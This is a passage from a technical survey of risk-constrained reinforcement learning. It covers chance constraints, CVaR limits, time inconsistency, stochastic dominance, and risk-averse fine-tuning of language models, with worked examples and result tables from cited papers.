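For δ = 2%, the mean must lie at least seven standard deviations below the budget, whereas about two would be enough if the cost were normally distributed. Unlike the chance constraint itself, this requirement depends on the size of violations, since raising B's rare cost to a million raises both the mean and the variance.

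Training also needs the variance to be written as a sum of per-step terms. If y is the cost so far, a step with cost c raises the square of the total by c² + 2yc. For example, a cost of 3 followed by a cost of 4 adds 9 and then 16 + 24 = 40, which gives 49, or 7². If the state includes y, a network can predict the expected square of the total in the same way it predicts the expected total.

The resulting algorithm, Canary, builds on constrained policy optimisation (CPO), which makes small updates that are predicted to raise reward and satisfy the constraint. If no small update can do both, Canary ignores reward for that update. It first brings the mean cost under the budget and then reduces the Cantelli quantity. Tangri and Calliess prove a bound on how much one update can violate the constraint, but the bound becomes infinite when costs are undiscounted, as in the experiments.

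Each method was trained 30 times on three tasks with δ = 2%. In EcoAnt, a four-legged robot runs on a limited battery. In PointGoal, a robot drives to targets past hazards. In IcyLake, an agent crosses a small grid with icy tiles. The figures are averages over the second half of training.

| Task | Method | Episodes over budget | Training runs within the 2% limit | Return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EcoAnt | Canary | 0.2% | 100% | 81 |
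| EcoAnt | CPO, counting violations | 3.0% | 0% | 203 |
| EcoAnt | CPO with a CVaR limit | 3.8% | 0% | 123 |
| PointGoal | Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| PointGoal | CPO, counting violations | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PointGoal | CPO with a CVaR limit | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| IcyLake | Canary | 1.6% | 87% | 0.67 |
| IcyLake | CPO, counting violations | 4.1% | 7% | 0.96 |
| IcyLake | CPO with a CVaR limit | 2.0% | 53% | 0.93 |

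Canary had the fewest violations on every task and the lowest return of the three methods. Unconstrained training had a return of 1,321 on EcoAnt but broke the budget in 69% of episodes. On PointGoal, the CVaR method was as reliable as Canary and had a higher average return, though its return varied a lot between runs.

On EcoAnt and PointGoal, Canary never settled at a policy that met its Cantelli constraint. The constraint requires the mean cost to be seven standard deviations below the budget, but it was typically 6.1 below on EcoAnt and 5.0 on PointGoal. The policies were still safe because Cantelli's inequality is loose, so their safety on these two tasks is an experimental result, not a guarantee. Some looseness was clearly necessary, because a normal distribution with the same mean and variance would have underestimated the violation rate by a factor of about two million on EcoAnt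 and 30,000 on PointGoal.

The Cantelli estimate's lower noise also depends on the task. Under the assumptions of Tangri and Calliess, its relative variance falls as more episodes have a nonzero cost. Battery use is a cost in every episode, so every episode in the batch helps reduce the variance. Policy B has a cost in only 1% of episodes, and a batch with none of those episodes gives a variance estimate of zero, so for B the method loses its advantage over counting violations.

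### When no episode may exceed the budget

If δ is zero, the budget must hold with probability one. Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, turn this case into an ordinary problem without constraints or multipliers. They add the remaining budget z to the state, starting at d and updated after each step as in Bäuerle and Ott's method for CVaR. They also change the reward:

- while z ≥ 0, the agent receives its usual reward
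- once z < 0, it receives a penalty of n at every step

Costs are never negative, so an overspent budget stays overspent. If the penalty n were infinite, any policy with a finite expected total would have to stay within budget with probability one, and the best such policy would also solve the constrained problem. Sootla and colleagues prove this on the condition that such a policy exists, but in a noisy environment there may be none. For example, if every trip carries a one-in-a-million risk of a crash whose cost exceeds the budget, no policy that makes trips can stay within budget with probability one.

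A program has to use a finite penalty parameter n, so enough extra reward can outweigh the penalty for a violation. If a violation brings penalties of 200 in total, the agent gains on average by accepting a violation risk of up to 0.5% for one extra unit of reward. The optimal values for finite n approach those of the strict problem as n grows, but this convergence does not bound the gap for any particular n.

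Because the method changes only the environment, it works with any reinforcement-learning algorithm. Sootla and colleagues tested it with three standard algorithms on a task of swinging a pendulum upright. Each method had five training runs, with 100 test episodes per run. None of the episodes using their method went over budget, while some of those using Lagrangian methods and CPO did. Five hundred episodes without a violation are good evidence that the violation rate is low, but they cannot show that it is zero.

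In a double-pendulum task, average limits failed even though nothing in the environment was random. The Lagrangian method and CPO learned to pursue reward from some starting positions and safety from others, which satisfied the limit on average. Sootla and colleagues also used this task to test their method with each of its two parts removed in turn. Without the penalty, the agent behaved like an unconstrained one. When the remaining budget was removed from the state, the agent could not tell how much it had left, so it left much of the budget unused and performed far worse. Removing the remaining budget from the state mattered little in the single-pendulum task, since all episodes began in nearly the same position and used the budget in a similar way.

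One policy can work for several budgets, as in the grid experiment of Ávila Pires and colleagues. A policy trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 kept costs within budgets of 40 and 80 better than one trained only with a budget of 60.

Raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but some reappeared at 10,000 and 100,000. Sootla and colleagues attribute this to numerical problems, since the ordinary per-step values lay between 0 and 1. In Safety Gym, a harder set of robot tasks whose states have dozens of dimensions, a few episodes still exceeded the budget at values of n for which training went well. The method also does nothing to prevent violations during training, when the agent learns about the penalty by incurring it.

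### Certificates for every policy at once

These methods leave open how much data is needed to be confident that a chance constraint holds. Lu and Yi (2026), in *Learning Chance-Constrained MDPs with Bellman Distributional Certificates*, answer this question for problems with finitely many states and actions and discounted costs. The learner knows the rewards and costs but not the transition probabilities, and it can use a simulator to sample the next state for any state and action.

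Lu and Yi compute an upper bound on the violation probability that is valid for all policies at once. Testing each policy separately would be wasteful, because there are exponentially many deterministic policies and the episodes used to test one provide little information about the others. A policy that looks safest among many may also look that way only by chance.

The algorithm divides the budget into small units, rounding the budget down and the cost of each step up. It stops counting costs after a fixed number of steps and reserves part of the budget for any that could follow. In the main experiment, the budget is 0.30, the reserve 0.005 and the unit 0.0015, which leaves 196 whole units for 48 steps. A cost of 0.1 at the first step uses 67 units. With a discount factor of 0.85, the same cost ten steps later uses 14. All the rounding is conservative, so a policy that stays within the rounded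 budget also stays within the real one.

The violation probability then follows from a backward calculation. Let q(s, b, h) be the probability of running out of budget from state s with b units left at step h. At the last step, q is 1 if b is negative and 0 otherwise. Before that,

q(s, b, h) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · q(s′, b − w, h + 1)

where the sum runs over next states s′, a is the policy's action and w is the number of units it uses. Suppose an action leads to a harmless state with probability 0.9 and otherwise to one from which the agent overspends half the time. The violation probability is then 0.05.

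The true transition probabilities P are unknown, so the learner draws n next states for each state-action pair and records their frequencies. It then considers every distribution whose KL divergence from those frequencies is small, with the frequencies as the first argument. This order lets the distributions give positive probability to next states that never appeared in the sample. With the settings of the main experiment and 5,000 samples per pair, such a state can still have a probability of about 0.7%. At each step of the backward calculation, the learner uses the allowed distribution that gives the highest violation probability.

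With a chosen high probability, all the true distributions are in their sets. The result is then at least the true violation probability for every policy, including one the learner picks after seeing the data. The algorithm returns the policy with the highest estimated reward among those that pass, or no policy if none pass.

### What a chance constraint costs in data

Lu and Yi prove that, apart from constants and logarithms, the total number of samples this takes is

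|S| · |A| · ( 1 / ((1 − γ)³ε²) + 1 / ((1 − γ)ρ²) )

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions and ε is the acceptable loss of expected return. The margin ρ defines the standard of comparison. The returned policy satisfies the original constraint at δ, and its return is within ε of the best policy whose rounded violation probability is at most δ − ρ, apart from any error in planning. With γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and ρ = 0.01, both terms in the bracket are 100,000. Halving the margin to 0.005 raises the second to 400,000.

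On some problems, every learner needs this many samples, again up to constants and logarithms. An earlier bound for deterministic policies grew with the square of the number of states, so the new bound is a large improvement when there are many states.

The first term is the same as for an ordinary MDP, and for a CMDP in which the returned policy may exceed the cost limit slightly. The second term comes from the need for certainty about the chance constraint close to its boundary. A CMDP that must meet its limit exactly also needs a margin, but that margin is an amount of cost, while ρ is a probability, so the two safety terms are not directly comparable. The result does show that controlling a whole episode's cost need not make the reward part of the problem harder to learn.

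This conclusion depends on two assumptions. Every action must have at most a fixed number of possible next states, however large the problem becomes. More importantly, the learner must have a planning oracle, a procedure that finds a nearly best policy among those that pass the test. The theorem covers only the number of samples, not the computing time of this search.

Lu and Yi prove that exact planning over deterministic policies is NP-hard even with known transitions. Their proof uses the knapsack problem, which is to choose the most valuable set of items under a weight limit. The agent sees the items one at a time and takes or leaves each, with value as reward and weight as cost. Nothing in this construction is random, so the cost equals its expected value, and planning over deterministic policies is just as hard with an expected-cost limit. The CMDP's computational advantage comes from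 allowing random policies. With known transitions, a linear program can also find the best random policy for the rounded chance constraint, but it needs a variable for every combination of state, action, remaining budget and step.

The rounding can also cause a policy that satisfies the real constraint to fail the rounded one, however much data there is. This can happen when the policy's total cost often falls just below the budget.

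In the main experiment, a controller charges and discharges a battery in a simulated power grid with 14 nodes, and the cost measures overloaded lines. The discounted total cost may exceed 0.30 in at most 15% of episodes. There are only 145 candidate policies, so the program can check them all without a special planner. With 1,000 samples for each of the 880 state-action pairs, no policy passed. With 1,500, the method returned a policy in 59 of 60 trials, and with 5,000 it found the best safe candidate every time.

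For comparison, Lu and Yi enforced the same requirement by limiting the expected cost to 0.15 × 0.30 = 0.045, which is sufficient by Markov's inequality. This version produced no policy with 10,000 samples per pair, and even with a million its return was 0.2% below the best. The gap was much larger on a smaller artificial task, where the return was 4.40 with the chance constraint and 3.91 with the expected-cost limit. A single violation in that task can incur a cost of nearly twice the budget, so the expected-cost limit allows far fewer violations than the chance constraint. Every policy that either version produced there was safe.

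Lu and Yi also give a method that learns from whole episodes without estimating transitions. It trains a randomized policy on the violation count, then tests the policy on fresh episodes and rejects it if the test is inconclusive. The theory guarantees only an approximate stationary point, where small changes to the policy no longer help, and this may not be the best policy. On the artificial task, which has only eight states where the agent makes a choice, training took 168 million episodes. The selected policy had a violation probability of 12.6%, within the limit of 13%, and a return of 4.30. A separate numerical search found a randomized policy with a return of 4.51.

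## Limits on the average of the worst outcomes

A chance constraint treats a rare cost of 100 and a rare cost of a million alike, as long as both exceed the budget. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst fraction α of outcomes, distinguishes them. At α = 1%, CVaR is 1 for policy A and 100 for policy B. At α = 5%, it is still 1 for policy A but falls to 20 for policy B, because B's worst 5% of episodes consist of the 1% that cost 100 and another 4% that cost nothing. Raising the rare cost to a million would multiply both of B's figures by 10,000.

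At α = 100%, CVaR is the expected cost, and as α approaches zero it approaches the worst possible cost. A CVaR limit implies a chance constraint. If the worst 5% of episodes cost at most 10 on average, then at most 5% of episodes can cost more than 10. A chance constraint does not imply a CVaR limit, since policy B costs more than 10 in only 1% of episodes but has a CVaR of 20 at α = 5%.

If costs are never negative, a limit on expected cost also bounds CVaR, because CVaR is at most the mean divided by α. Policy B reaches this bound at both values of α. A designer who wants a CVaR of at most 20 at α = 5% could therefore limit the expected cost to 1. That limit would needlessly rule out a policy that always costs 2, even though its CVaR is only 2.

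### Training with a threshold

The worst 5% of episodes are easy to find in a finished batch, but they change whenever the policy does. A formula that R. Tyrrell Rockafellar and Stanislav Uryasev published in 2000 avoids the sorting. It is the identity behind Bäuerle and Ott's method:

CVaR(C) = min over s of { s + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − s)] }

For policy B at α = 5%, a threshold of s = 0 gives 20 and s = 50 gives 60, so 0 is the better choice. Raising s by a small amount adds that amount to the first term and lowers the second by Pr(C > s)/α times that amount. These changes cancel when a fraction α of episodes have C > s, so the best threshold is the 1 − α quantile.

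Every other threshold gives a value that is at least as high as the true CVaR. Training can therefore search for the policy and the threshold together:

maximise E[R] over π and s, subject to s + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − s)] ≤ d

Any pair that meets this limit also meets the CVaR limit, even if s is not the exact quantile. Adding a Lagrange multiplier λ gives a loop with three updates after each batch of episodes:

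- **Policy:** subtract (λ/α) · max(0, C − s) from the return of each episode and take a policy-gradient step.
- **Threshold:** s ← s + η · (p/α − 1), where p is the share of episodes that cost more than s.
- **Multiplier:** λ ← max(0, λ + η · (K − d)), where K is the current estimate of s + (1/α) · E[max(0, C − s)].

Suppose α = 5%, the limit d is 25 and the threshold s is 20, and 8 episodes out of 100 exceed the threshold by a combined 40. The average excess over all 100 episodes is 0.4, so K is 20 + 0.4/0.05 = 28. The multiplier λ rises because 28 is above the limit, and the threshold rises because 8% is more than 5%. An episode with a cost of 30 receives a penalty of 200λ, while one with a cost of 19 receives none. Since the penalty depends on the episode's total cost, the policy again needs the running cost in its state to respond well.

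Yinlam Chow and colleagues developed the Lagrangian approach to such limits in *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2018). They did not establish how the solution of the penalised problem relates to that of the original one, as Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues point out in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025). The no-duality-gap result for CMDPs does not carry over directly, because a CVaR limit is not convex in the distribution of outcomes.

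### When only a few episodes count

With α = 1%, a batch of 100 episodes contains one tail episode on average. The other 99 take time to simulate but contribute almost nothing to the constraint's part of the policy update. The tail episode's excess is multiplied by 100, so a single episode can dominate the update. Collecting ten tail episodes takes about 200 episodes at α = 5% and about 1,000 at α = 1%.

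A small α can also stop an agent from learning from its successes. Suppose an agent maximises the average return of its worst 5% of episodes, and at first every episode fails with a return of 0. If it discovers a way to succeed in 1% of episodes, the worst 5% still all fail. The objective stays at 0 until more than 95% of episodes succeed. The problem is milder when CVaR appears only in a cost limit, because the reward is still averaged over all episodes. Even then, lowering a cost that is already below the threshold does not help the agent meet the constraint.

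One remedy is to assume a shape for the cost distribution, so that ordinary episodes also provide information about the tail. Worst-case soft actor-critic, a method from 2021, fits a normal distribution and computes CVaR from its mean and standard deviation. For a normal distribution, the CVaR is the mean plus 2.06 standard deviations at α = 5%, and plus 2.67 at α = 1%. Policy B has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 9.95, so the formula gives about 21.5 at α = 5%, close to the true 20. At α = 1% it gives 27.5, but the true value is 100.

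Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Extreme Value Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, model only the tail. Their method, EVO, relies on a theorem from extreme value theory. For many distributions, the amount by which outcomes exceed a high threshold approximately follows a generalized Pareto distribution:

Pr(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ sets the typical size of an excess, and a larger shape ξ makes very large ones more common. EVO uses the mean cost as the threshold and fits σ and ξ to the episodes above it. It then finds the excess q that a chosen share of those episodes stays below, and requires

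E[C] + q ≤ d

This limits an estimated quantile, not CVaR, and is in effect an expected-cost limit with a safety margin that depends on the fitted tail. With σ = 5, ξ = 0.2 and a share of 90%, the margin q is 14.6, so a budget of 25 requires a mean of at most 10.4. If ξ is 0.5, the margin grows to 21.6. One could also compute a CVaR from the fitted distribution. With ξ = 0.2, the excesses larger than 14.6 average 24.5, so using that average as the margin would require a mean of at most 0.5.

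Tail episodes become rarer as the policy improves, so EVO also reuses episodes from earlier policies. It multiplies each old cost by the ratio of the new policy's action probability to the old policy's. This correction works for estimating an average, but it can distort a tail. If the new policy is twice as likely to take an action, an old cost of 10 enters the fit as 20, even though a cost of 20 may never have occurred. EVO also replays samples with extreme rewards or costs more often than ordinary ones.

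Gao and colleagues compared EVO with CPO, worst-case soft actor-critic, Sauté RL and other methods on eight robot tasks, with a cost limit of 25 and six training runs per method. EVO's average cost quickly fell below the limit and stayed there, with returns comparable to CPO's. CPO exceeded the limit on one navigation task, and worst-case soft actor-critic clearly exceeded it on two tasks. Gao and colleagues report zero constraint violations, but their training curves plot average cost, not the cost of each episode. They also scored each method by dividing its average return by its share of episodes over the limit. EVO had the best score on seven tasks and was slightly behind Sauté RL on the eighth.

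Any method with a safety margin should violate a limit less often than one without, so a more informative comparison is with a version of EVO that replaces the adaptive margin with a constant quantile constraint. That version also met the limit, but its returns were lower. The fitting adds about eight seconds to a twelve-hour training run, and 20 tail samples were enough on the tasks where Gao and colleagues varied the number.

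The Pareto approximation holds for high thresholds, but the mean is often not a high threshold. The guarantee of zero violation covers only the expected cost. If q is larger than CPO's bound on how far one update can overshoot, the next policy's expected cost stays within the limit.

### Limits on the cost of single steps

Lee and colleagues avoid the running total by applying CVaR to the cost of a single step instead of a whole episode. Their limit concerns the worst fraction α of the steps that the policy takes, weighted by the occupancy measure. For a fixed threshold t, each step then has an ordinary cost of

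t + (1/α) · max(0, c − t)

where c is the original cost of the step. The problem becomes a CMDP with a modified cost, and the state does not have to change.

This per-step limit differs from a limit on the CVaR of an episode's total. The three rules for the warehouse robot all send it through the loading bay on 30% of its ten daily trips. With α = 50%, the worst half of trips has an average cost of 0.6 under every rule. But the CVaR of the daily total at α = 10% is 3 if the robot always crosses on the first three trips, and 10 if it chooses at random each morning whether to cross on all trips or none. A per-step limit is therefore better suited to enforcing a speed limit than to capping accumulated damage.

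CVaR is one of a family of measures called optimized certainty equivalents, and the method works for all of them. In cost form, each is the minimum over t of t + E[g(C − t)], for some function g that gives more weight to costs above t than to costs below it. CVaR uses g(u) = max(0, u)/α. Setting g(u) = (exp(λu) − 1)/λ, where λ is the risk setting, gives the exponential utility from the discussion of dynamic programming.

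For a fixed t, the problem has no duality gap, as in other CMDPs, as long as some policy stays strictly within the limit. Lee and colleagues assume that such a policy exists for every t in some interval containing the best one. The penalised problem then has the same optimal value as the original, apart from a small loss if a neural network cannot represent every policy. In practice nobody knows the interval, so the program searches over all plausible thresholds. Whether the result holds without this assumption is an open problem. The proof that the training loop converges also assumes that the policy optimiser always comes close to the best policy for the current penalty.

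That optimiser can be any standard algorithm. Lee and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how much each update changes the policy. PPO trains the policy on the penalised reward with t and λ fixed. The program then freezes the policy, collects new episodes and uses them to update t and λ.

The experiments used simulated robots from Safety-Gymnasium with α = 30%. In four running tasks, the limit applied to the robot's speed, and random noise disturbed its actions. The threshold t settled near the speed that the trained robot exceeded on 30% of steps, as the theory predicts. In four navigation tasks, each forbidden step had a cost of 1. The figures below are averages over the last ten test episodes.

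| Navigation task | Cost, unconstrained PPO | Cost, CVaR limit | Reward, unconstrained PPO | Reward, CVaR limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Button | 150.8 | 0 | 24.3 | 2.6 |
| Circle | 206.7 | 0 | 60.2 | 39.2 |
| Goal | 45.1 | 0 | 21.9 | 13.6 |
| Push | 38.5 | 0 | 0.9 | 2.4 |

The navigation results do not show an advantage of limiting CVaR over limiting the expected cost. The limit was zero and the step cost was never negative, so the worst 30% of steps can average zero only if every step has zero cost. An expected-cost limit of zero requires the same. The constraint also reduced the robot's reward by almost 90% on the Button task. Training took between 5 and 18 million steps, and the step sizes for t and λ needed extensive tuning.

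### Why the best plan changes halfway through

When CVaR applies to an episode's total cost, an agent that recalculates it along the way can abandon its best plan. Suppose a robot's morning costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. In the afternoon, it can accept a sure cost of 3 or take a gamble that has a 20% chance of costing 12 and otherwise costs nothing. With α = 50%, the four possible plans have the following CVaR for the whole day.

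| After a morning cost of 0 | After a morning cost of 10 | CVaR of the day's total |
|---|---|---|
| Sure cost | Gamble | 12.4 |
| Gamble | Gamble | 12.8 |
| Sure cost | Sure cost | 13.0 |
| Gamble | Sure cost | 13.0 |

After a cost of 10, the day is in the worst half whatever happens next, so any further cost counts in full. The robot should therefore choose the gamble, which has the lower average cost, 2.4. After a cost of 0, the sure cost keeps the day out of the worst half, while the gamble could bring the total to 12.

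If the robot recalculates at noon and considers only the afternoon, it chooses the sure cost of 3 even after a high-cost morning, because the worst half of the gamble's outcomes averages 4.8. Its CVaR for the day then rises from 12.4 to 13. This conflict between the original plan and the later calculation is called time inconsistency.

Bäuerle and Ott's remaining threshold keeps the robot to its original plan. If s = 10 in the morning, a morning cost of 10 reduces the threshold to 0, so every afternoon cost is an excess. A morning cost of 0 leaves the threshold at 10, so the sure cost produces no excess.

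The alternative is to change the measure by calculating CVaR for the afternoon first and then taking the CVaR of those values across the two mornings. *Markov Decision Processes with Recursive Risk Measures* (2020) cites a proof that the only time-consistent risk measures are those built up step by step in this way. But the result is no longer the average over the worst half of days. For the plan in the first row of the table, it is 14.8 instead of 12.4. Over ten steps, taking the worst half each time can put all the weight on outcomes with a probability of about one in a thousand.

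### A decomposition that fails

A running total can take infinitely many values, so many researchers tried to replace it with a running risk level, which lies between 0 and 1. In the example above, the worst half of days are those with a morning cost of 10. The risk level for the afternoon after such a morning is therefore 100%, which means a plain average, so the robot correctly chooses the gamble.

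Hau, Delage and colleagues (2023) prove in *On Dynamic Programming Decompositions of Static Risk Measures in Markov Decision Processes* that this approach can fail when used to choose a policy. The error remains even with a finer grid of risk levels, and it affects an algorithm that Chow and colleagues published in 2015 and several later ones, including one for planning the motion of automated vehicles.

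Suppose a robot enters room 1 or room 2 with equal probability, and α is 50%. Room 2 always costs 5. In room 1, the robot can accept a sure cost of 8 or take a gamble that costs 20 with 20% probability and nothing otherwise. If it accepts the sure cost, the worst half of episodes are those in room 1, which cost 8 each. If it gambles, the worst half consists of the 10% of episodes that cost 20 and another 40% that cost 5, which also average 8. Any random choice between the two also gives 8, but the decomposition gives a CVaR of 6.5.

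The discrepancy comes from reversing the order of two choices. For a fixed policy, CVaR is the highest average over all ways of dividing the worst half between the rooms. That average is 8 for both actions. With the sure cost, the worst half comes entirely from room 1, and with the gamble, one fifth of it does. The decomposition fixes a division first and then lets the robot choose the better action for it. The worst division the robot can then face is an even one. At the risk level this sets, both actions have a value of 8 in room 1, and room 2 has a value of 5, so the average is 6.5. No policy achieves this, because a policy must choose its action without knowing the division.

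The decomposition is still correct for evaluating a fixed policy. Hau and colleagues also prove that a similar decomposition works for choosing a policy when the measure is a quantile, and that methods which track the running total are unaffected.

### Risk-averse language models

Risk-Averse RLHF, which Sapana Chaudhary and colleagues introduced in 2024, applies CVaR to a language model's responses. For each prompt, it maximises the average score of the worst fraction α of responses, where the score is the reward minus the usual KL penalty. In training, it updates the model on the lowest-scoring of the sampled responses.

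The objective then averages the per-prompt CVaRs, which can hide a bad prompt. Suppose responses to one prompt in ten always have a cost of 10 and responses to the others always have a cost of 0. The average of the per-prompt CVaRs is 1, but the worst tenth of all responses pooled together has an average cost of 10.

A model trained this way has a fixed α. In *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a single model that takes α as an input, so a user can choose it for each request. During training, they draw a value of α for each prompt and sample several responses. A second network predicts the threshold between the tail and the rest for that prompt and α. To make the language model respond to α, a small network uses it to mix five sets of additional parameters in the attention layers, which combine information from different parts of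 the text. This adds about 1% to the parameter count and 8% to the training time.

The weight that each response receives in the policy update shows how learning from good outcomes becomes blunted. Leaving aside a term from the KL penalty, the weight is

t − (1/α) · max(0, t − G)

where G is the response's score and t is the threshold. With t = 2 and α = 10%, responses with scores of 2.1 and 5 both have a weight of 2, so the update does not favour the much better one. A score of 1 has a weight of −8. Small values of α also make the update noisy. If the program samples eight responses to a prompt, 43% of such groups contain none from the worst tenth. The bounds that Liu and colleagues prove on the squared error of their gradient estimates grow in proportion to 1/α² as α becomes small.

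Their main experiments used Pythia-70M, a very small language model with 70 million parameters. They trained it with α at 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, and tested it at values in between. The table gives the average over the worst 20% and the worst 80% of outputs on two tasks. In the first, a cost model scores how harmful the responses are, and lower is better. In the second, the language model completes film reviews, and a classifier scores how positive they are from 0 to 1.

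| Model | Harm cost, worst 20% | Harm cost, worst 80% | Positivity, worst 20% | Positivity, worst 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 2.83 | 2.38 | 0.52 | 0.57 |
| Risk level stated in the prompt, no training | −0.98 | −1.63 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 10% | −8.48 | −9.14 | 0.66 | 0.79 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, α = 90% | −5.57 | −8.74 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Risk-Averse RLHF, trained at the tested α | −8.58 | −9.21 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
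| Risk-conditioned model | −8.54 | −9.19 | 0.67 | 0.90 |

The risk-conditioned model came very close to separate models trained for each value of α. An adjustable α had little value on the harm task, though, because the model trained at 10% was almost as good at every setting. The film reviews are a better case for adjusting α, because training at 90% gave the higher score over the worst 80% of reviews but a much lower one over the worst 20%. The review scores had standard deviations of about 0.2 to 0.3 across the five training runs, so only the larger differences are meaningful.

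Both methods make the tail as good as they can, but neither enforces a limit, because they have no maximum d for the tail's cost and no multiplier that rises when the tail is too harmful. Setting α to 10% defines the tail as the worst tenth of responses, but those responses may still be unacceptable. Liu and colleagues also note that there is no generally accepted procedure for choosing α, which designers usually set by regulation or by comparing several values.

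## Requiring the whole cost distribution to improve on a reference

A limit on CVaR requires a fraction α and a maximum d, and neither is easy to choose. A designer who already has a policy with acceptable costs can instead use it as the reference and require the new policy's costs to be at least as good across the whole distribution. This kind of comparison is called stochastic dominance.

### First-order and second-order dominance

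Let C be the cost under the new policy and C_ref the cost under the reference. The new policy dominates the reference in the first order if

Pr(C > η) ≤ Pr(C_ref > η) for every threshold η

This amounts to a chance constraint at every possible budget, where δ is the reference's violation probability at that budget. In terms of quantiles, the condition is Q(q) ≤ Q_ref(q) for every q between 0 and 1, where Q(q) is the q quantile of the cost.

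Neither policy A nor policy B from the earlier table has first-order dominance over the other. Policy A's cost always exceeds 0.5, while B's does so in only 1% of episodes, so A does not dominate B. But B's cost exceeds 10 in 1% of episodes and A's never does, so B does not dominate A. A policy can therefore fail this test because of its lowest-cost episodes, which hardly matter to a designer worried about accidents.

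Second-order dominance is more lenient. It compares the average excess over each threshold:

E[max(0, C − η)] ≤ E[max(0, C_ref − η)] for every threshold η

At η = 0, the average excess is 1 for both policies. At η = 1, it is 0 for A and 0.99 for B, and at η = 50, it is 0 for A and 0.5 for B. A's average excess is never higher than B's, so A dominates B in the second order. Cen, Mei and colleagues note in *Beyond Expectations* (2024) that second-order dominance is equivalent to comparing CVaR at every α.

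With dominance, the designer also doesn't have to choose a penalty function. First-order dominance means that the average penalty is no higher than the reference's under any penalty that never falls as the cost rises, and second-order dominance means the same for any such penalty that is also convex. But dominance is hard to enforce because it requires many comparisons. According to *Learning to Optimize with Stochastic Dominance Constraints* (Dai, Xue and colleagues, 2023), the standard exact formulations need a number of extra variables that grows with the square of the number of possible outcomes, so a thousand cost levels would need about a million variables. For first-order dominance, these variables must also be whole numbers, which makes the problem even harder. The paper's algorithm uses random batches and applies a penalty only at thresholds where the current batch breaks the constraint.

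Many pairs of policies are incomparable, as A and B are in the first order, so there may be no policy that dominates all others. The usual approach is to maximise an average among the policies that dominate a fixed reference. Cen and colleagues object that this cannot distinguish between two acceptable policies with the same average, even if one dominates the other. Their method repeatedly replaces the reference with the current policy and looks for one that dominates it, until it finds no improvement.

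### Dominance over the costs of single steps

In problems that continue indefinitely, a dominance constraint on the costs of single steps fits into the linear program for CMDPs. Haskell and Jain (2018), in *Stochastic dominance-constrained Markov decision processes*, prove this for second-order dominance. They write the problem mainly in terms of rewards, but the cost version is analogous. With x for the occupancy measure and Y for a random cost drawn from the reference distribution, the constraint is

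Σ x(s, a) · max(0, c(s, a) − η) ≤ E[max(0, Y − η)] for every threshold η

The left side is linear in x, so each threshold adds an ordinary expected-cost limit with a modified cost. If Y has finitely many possible values, checking the thresholds equal to those values is enough.

Suppose the warehouse robot's trips cost 0 through the corridor, 1 if it crosses the loading bay slowly and 4 if it crosses quickly. Under the reference, 50% of trips cost 0, 40% cost 1 and 10% cost 4. The constraint then requires an average cost of at most 0.8, an average excess over 1 of at most 0.3, and no trip costing more than 4. A robot that crosses slowly on 80% of its trips and uses the corridor for the rest meets all three limits. It does not dominate the reference in the first order, because 80% of its trips have a positive cost, compared with 50% under the reference. First-order dominance would also be a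 linear constraint here, since it limits the share of trips above each cost level.

Haskell and Jain explain that their constraints are linear because the linear program chooses the frequencies directly. Constraints in earlier work were nonlinear because those formulations choose a decision and then calculate its random outcome, which can depend on the decision in a complicated way.

Each threshold has its own Lagrange multiplier λ(η). Together they add a penalty to every step:

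u(c) = Σ λ(η) · max(0, c − η)

For example, with multipliers of 0.5 at η = 0 and 1 at η = 1, the penalty is 0.5 for a slow crossing and 5 for a fast one. The penalty function is always increasing and convex, and solving the program determines its shape. Haskell and Jain prove that there is no duality gap, so the optimal value of an ordinary MDP with reward r − u(c), plus a constant for the reference, equals the optimal value of the constrained problem.

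Like the per-step CVaR limit of Lee and colleagues, this constraint applies to single steps and not to an episode's total, so it cannot distinguish between the warehouse robot's three rules for crossing the bay. Adding a discount factor does not change this. Haskell and Jain say their discounted version aims to control the distribution of the discounted total, but its constraint adds up the shortfalls of separate steps. In cost terms, if ten steps each cost 1, none exceeds a threshold of 1, although their total is 10.

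Constraining the total cost again requires a running total in the state. *Risk Aversion in Finite Markov Decision Processes Using Total Cost Criteria* (2016) adds a rounded running cost to the state and computes the distribution of the total from the occupancy measure of the larger problem. The dominance constraints remain linear, but the program is much larger.

### Turning dominance into a training signal for language models

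Safe RLHF's cost model gives each complete response a single cost, so there is no difference between steps and totals. Risk-sensitive Alignment via Dominance (RAD), a method by Chittepu and colleagues, replaces Safe RLHF's limit on the average cost with a comparison of cost distributions. The reference is the model before reinforcement learning.

Two quantities describe how the trained model's costs compare with the reference's. The first adds up the quantiles where the trained model is better, and the second those where it is worse:

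G = ∫ max(0, Q_ref(q) − Q(q)) dq

V = ∫ max(0, Q(q) − Q_ref(q)) dq

First-order dominance means V, the reverse gap, is zero. RAD instead requires the improvement G to be at least a chosen amount κ. It trains the model on its usual reward, including the KL penalty, plus λ · (G − κ), where λ is a Lagrange multiplier.

To estimate G, the program samples responses from both models, scores them with the cost model and compares the same quantiles of each set. Suppose three quantiles of the trained model's costs are −3, 1 and 6, and those of the reference are −1, 2 and 4. The trained model's costs are lower by 2 and 1 at the first two quantiles and higher by 2 at the third, so G is (2 + 1)/3 = 1 and V is 2/3.

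Pairing the sorted values in this way also solves an optimal-transport problem, because it matches trained costs x with reference costs y so that the total of max(0, y − x) is as small as possible. RAD takes this identity from *Distributional Preference Alignment of LLMs via Optimal Transport* (Melnyk, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024), whose method trains a language model on examples of good and bad responses and penalises quantiles at which the required dominance fails. RAD instead rewards the quantiles at which the trained model is already better.

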